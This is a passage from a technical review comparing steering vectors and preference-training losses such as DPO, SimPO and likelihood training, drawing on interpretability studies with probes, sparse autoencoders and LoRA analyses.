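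The cosine also counts all directions equally, although some matter much more than others. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) found that vectors controlling refusal keep most of their effect when 85 to 96 per cent of their numbers are set to zero. The important numbers partly overlapped across steering methods, and at the same layer the vectors worked through interchangeable circuits. These circuits mainly changed what attention heads copy from a token, rather than which tokens they attend to. Freezing all attention scores lowered performance by only 8.83 per cent. If concept vectors work the same way, those trained with RePS and those trained with the likelihood loss probably work through the same circuits, which one could test by exchanging only their important numbers.

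### Length doesn't explain the score gap, but calibration might explain part of it

A difference in length alone should hardly affect the steering scores, because AxBench chooses the factor after training. Suppose a concept needs a shift of length 300. A vector of length 30 needs a factor of 10, which is one of the 14 options. A vector of length 20 needs a factor of 15, and the nearest options, 14 and 16, are within 7 per cent of that. Length would cause a serious problem only if the right factor were below 2 or above 50. In this example, the vector would have to be longer than 150 or shorter than 6, and the actual lengths are about 20 to 30.

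Calibration, meaning how well the chosen factor suits the vector, is a better candidate because AxBench's choice of factor is noisy. If RePS vectors work well over a wider range of factors, a poor choice lowers their scores less, so their average score is higher even if both losses have the same best score.

In experiments by Bao and colleagues, training the factor together with the vector roughly halved the advantage of the preference loss, so the handling of the factor may account for up to half of the gap. However, joint training can also change the direction that the vector learns. A cleaner test would rescale the existing vectors to equal length, try many closely spaced shifts, and compare both the highest score and the width of the peak.

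*Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (2025) sets the length of its steering vector without training. It builds candidate vectors from the hidden states of preference data, selects the one that best matches the average state of the chosen responses, and rescales it to the length of that average state. Applying the same rule to vectors from both losses would be a simple way to remove length from the comparison.

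### Six preference methods with the same LoRA

Inspections of LoRA cover more losses but omit the most important one for this comparison, likelihood loss on its own. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used six methods to train a rank-16 LoRA on the four attention matrices of three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using variants of the UltraFeedback preference dataset. The methods were DPO, SimPO, GRPO, PPO (an older reinforcement-learning algorithm), KTO (which learns from single responses labelled good or bad) and ORPO (which adds a preference penalty to the likelihood loss).

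The study trained no LoRA with the likelihood loss alone and used the untouched model as its baseline, so it can compare preference methods with one another but not with likelihood training.

The main tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states. For each pair, Sinha and colleagues subtracted the rejected response's final hidden state from the chosen response's, and trained the probe to distinguish this difference from its negative. According to an appendix, the states were taken at the final token of the prompt, but the two states would be identical there. In each cell below, the first figure is the probe's percentage accuracy at the best layer, and the second is the model's score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark.

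| Method | Learning rate, in millionths | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | – | 84.4, 6.33 | 89.0, 7.35 | 76.6, 4.84 |
| DPO | 0.5 | 80.3, 6.45 | 84.7, 7.39 | 76.7, 4.70 |
| SimPO | 0.5 | 84.6, 6.62 | 89.1, 7.33 | 76.6, 4.59 |
| KTO | 0.5 | 95.8, 6.31 | 97.0, 7.28 | 92.2, 4.70 |
| GRPO | 1 | 94.6, 6.36 | 94.8, 7.35 | 81.8, 4.69 |
| PPO | 3 | 84.7, 6.23 | 89.0, 7.37 | 76.6, 4.94 |
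| ORPO | 5 | 78.6, 2.12 | 85.4, 5.41 | 76.9, 4.70 |

Probe accuracy is a poor measure of answer quality. KTO raised probe accuracy by 11.4 points on Llama but barely changed the MT-Bench score, while DPO lowered probe accuracy by 4.1 points and slightly raised the MT-Bench score. Apart from the two ORPO collapses, every MT-Bench score stayed within 0.3 of the original model's.

ORPO, the only method with a likelihood term, collapsed on Llama and Qwen. Its learning rate was ten times that of DPO, which could explain the collapse, so this result isn't evidence against likelihood training.

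DPO and SimPO are easier to compare because they shared the dataset, learning rate and batch size. DPO lowered probe accuracy on Llama and Qwen, while SimPO left it unchanged. SimPO trains on fixed pairs, as DPO does, so iterative improvement can't explain the difference, even though Sinha and colleagues group SimPO with PPO among methods that improve the model iteratively. SimPO may have changed the model very little. One pass over roughly 60,000 pairs in batches of 32 makes about 1,900 updates, which at this learning rate can move each LoRA parameter by at most about 0.001. Thakkar and colleagues trained their LoRAs with DPO at a learning rate a hundred times higher.

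Sinha and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders and tracked the feature, or direction, that was most active on average in each original model. ORPO weakened this feature considerably in Llama and Qwen, but not in SmolLM. The paper describes a dictionary of 4,096 features but discusses feature number 15,132, and it doesn't explain the mismatch.

Finally, Sinha and colleagues trained crosscoders, which learn one set of features for the original and the trained model together. Most features were common to both models. DPO tended to rotate these shared features, while ORPO tended to weaken them. But 94 to 97 per cent of the crosscoders' features never became active, so these patterns come from the remaining 3 to 6 per cent. They also acknowledge that none of the tools tests whether a feature causes the model's behaviour.

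### Is a DPO update close to one vector?

Raina and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO acts like a steering vector. In their spectral analyses, a single direction dominates the upper layers, and they conclude that DPO teaches a model to act aligned without changing what it believes. The claim about beliefs goes further than the claim about steering, because a change along one direction could also affect what a model represents as true.

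The argument is based on the two-token case from the section on gradients, in which the log-probability gap follows one fixed direction. *MetaSteer* points out that for complete responses, this holds exactly only at the position where the two responses first differ. After that, each response has its own context, so the direction is no longer fixed. The claim that all examples share a direction also depends on a local approximation, so it needs evidence from trained models.

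In earlier work, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues used DPO to make GPT2-medium and Llama2-7b less toxic and studied how the models changed. A common explanation was that DPO adds an offset to the hidden states that keeps the most toxic neurons from activating. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* found that switching those neurons off directly accounted for only 31.8 per cent of the reduction in toxicity. DPO also made anti-toxic neurons more active. This refutes the explanation based on toxic neurons alone, but not the idea of an offset, since one vector could suppress some neurons and activate others.

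Sinha and colleagues report probe results that raise a different objection, though they don't draw this inference. If DPO added the same vector to every hidden state at the probed layer, subtracting the rejected state from the chosen one would cancel that vector, and probe accuracy at that layer couldn't change. But accuracy fell on two of the three models. A constant shift at an earlier layer could still lower it, because the layers in between aren't linear.

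*MetaSteer* shows that a DPO update can also be far from a single vector. It trains low-rank adapters on the attention matrices with one DPO run over thousands of concepts, and the model receives the concept along with the instruction. The same trained weights must therefore produce a different shift for each concept. On concepts held out of training, Gemma-2-2B had a steering score of 1.51 with these adapters, compared with 1.05 with prompting. The average shift matched the usual difference-of-averages vector well for some concepts and less well for others. The shift depends on context because the training data pools many concepts, so a DPO run on one concept could still produce an update close to a single direction.

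### What a narrow update would mean for small families

A shift in one direction isn't necessarily a constant vector. Suppose DPO moves the hidden state of token $i$ by $a_i d$, where the direction $d$ is always the same but the amount $a_i$ varies. The best constant vector is $\bar{a}\,d$, with $\bar{a}$ the average amount, and it reproduces this share of the total squared shift:

$$\frac{\bar{a}^2}{\text{average of } a_i^2}$$

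The share is 1 if every token moves by the same amount, one half if half the tokens move by 2 and the rest don't move, and zero if half move by $+1$ and half by $-1$. A rank-1 LoRA can vary the amount, because its output depends on the hidden state it receives. So a DPO update dominated by one direction is a good reason to expect a very low-rank LoRA to work, but a weaker reason to expect a single steering vector to work.

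The BiPO results fit the prediction that small families lose little under a DPO-type loss. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, BiPO vectors scored higher than the larger LoRAs in three of four settings and slightly lower in the fourth, but both scored so badly that their order means little. Xu and colleagues got a much better score, 0.631, from a vector trained with a BiPO-style loss on Gemma-2-9B, so a single vector can learn something useful from this kind of loss.

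A narrow update would favour DPO for small families only if likelihood training produced a broader one, which existing evidence doesn't show. In the forum post *alignment may be localized*, a low-rank approximation of middle-layer activations transferred nearly all of the preference effect from an instruction-tuned model to its base model. Instruction tuning usually includes likelihood training, so the narrowness may be common to all fine-tuning. To test this, one could train a full model on the same pairs with each loss, measure how many directions each change needs, and check how much of each change a vector and a rank-1 LoRA can reproduce.
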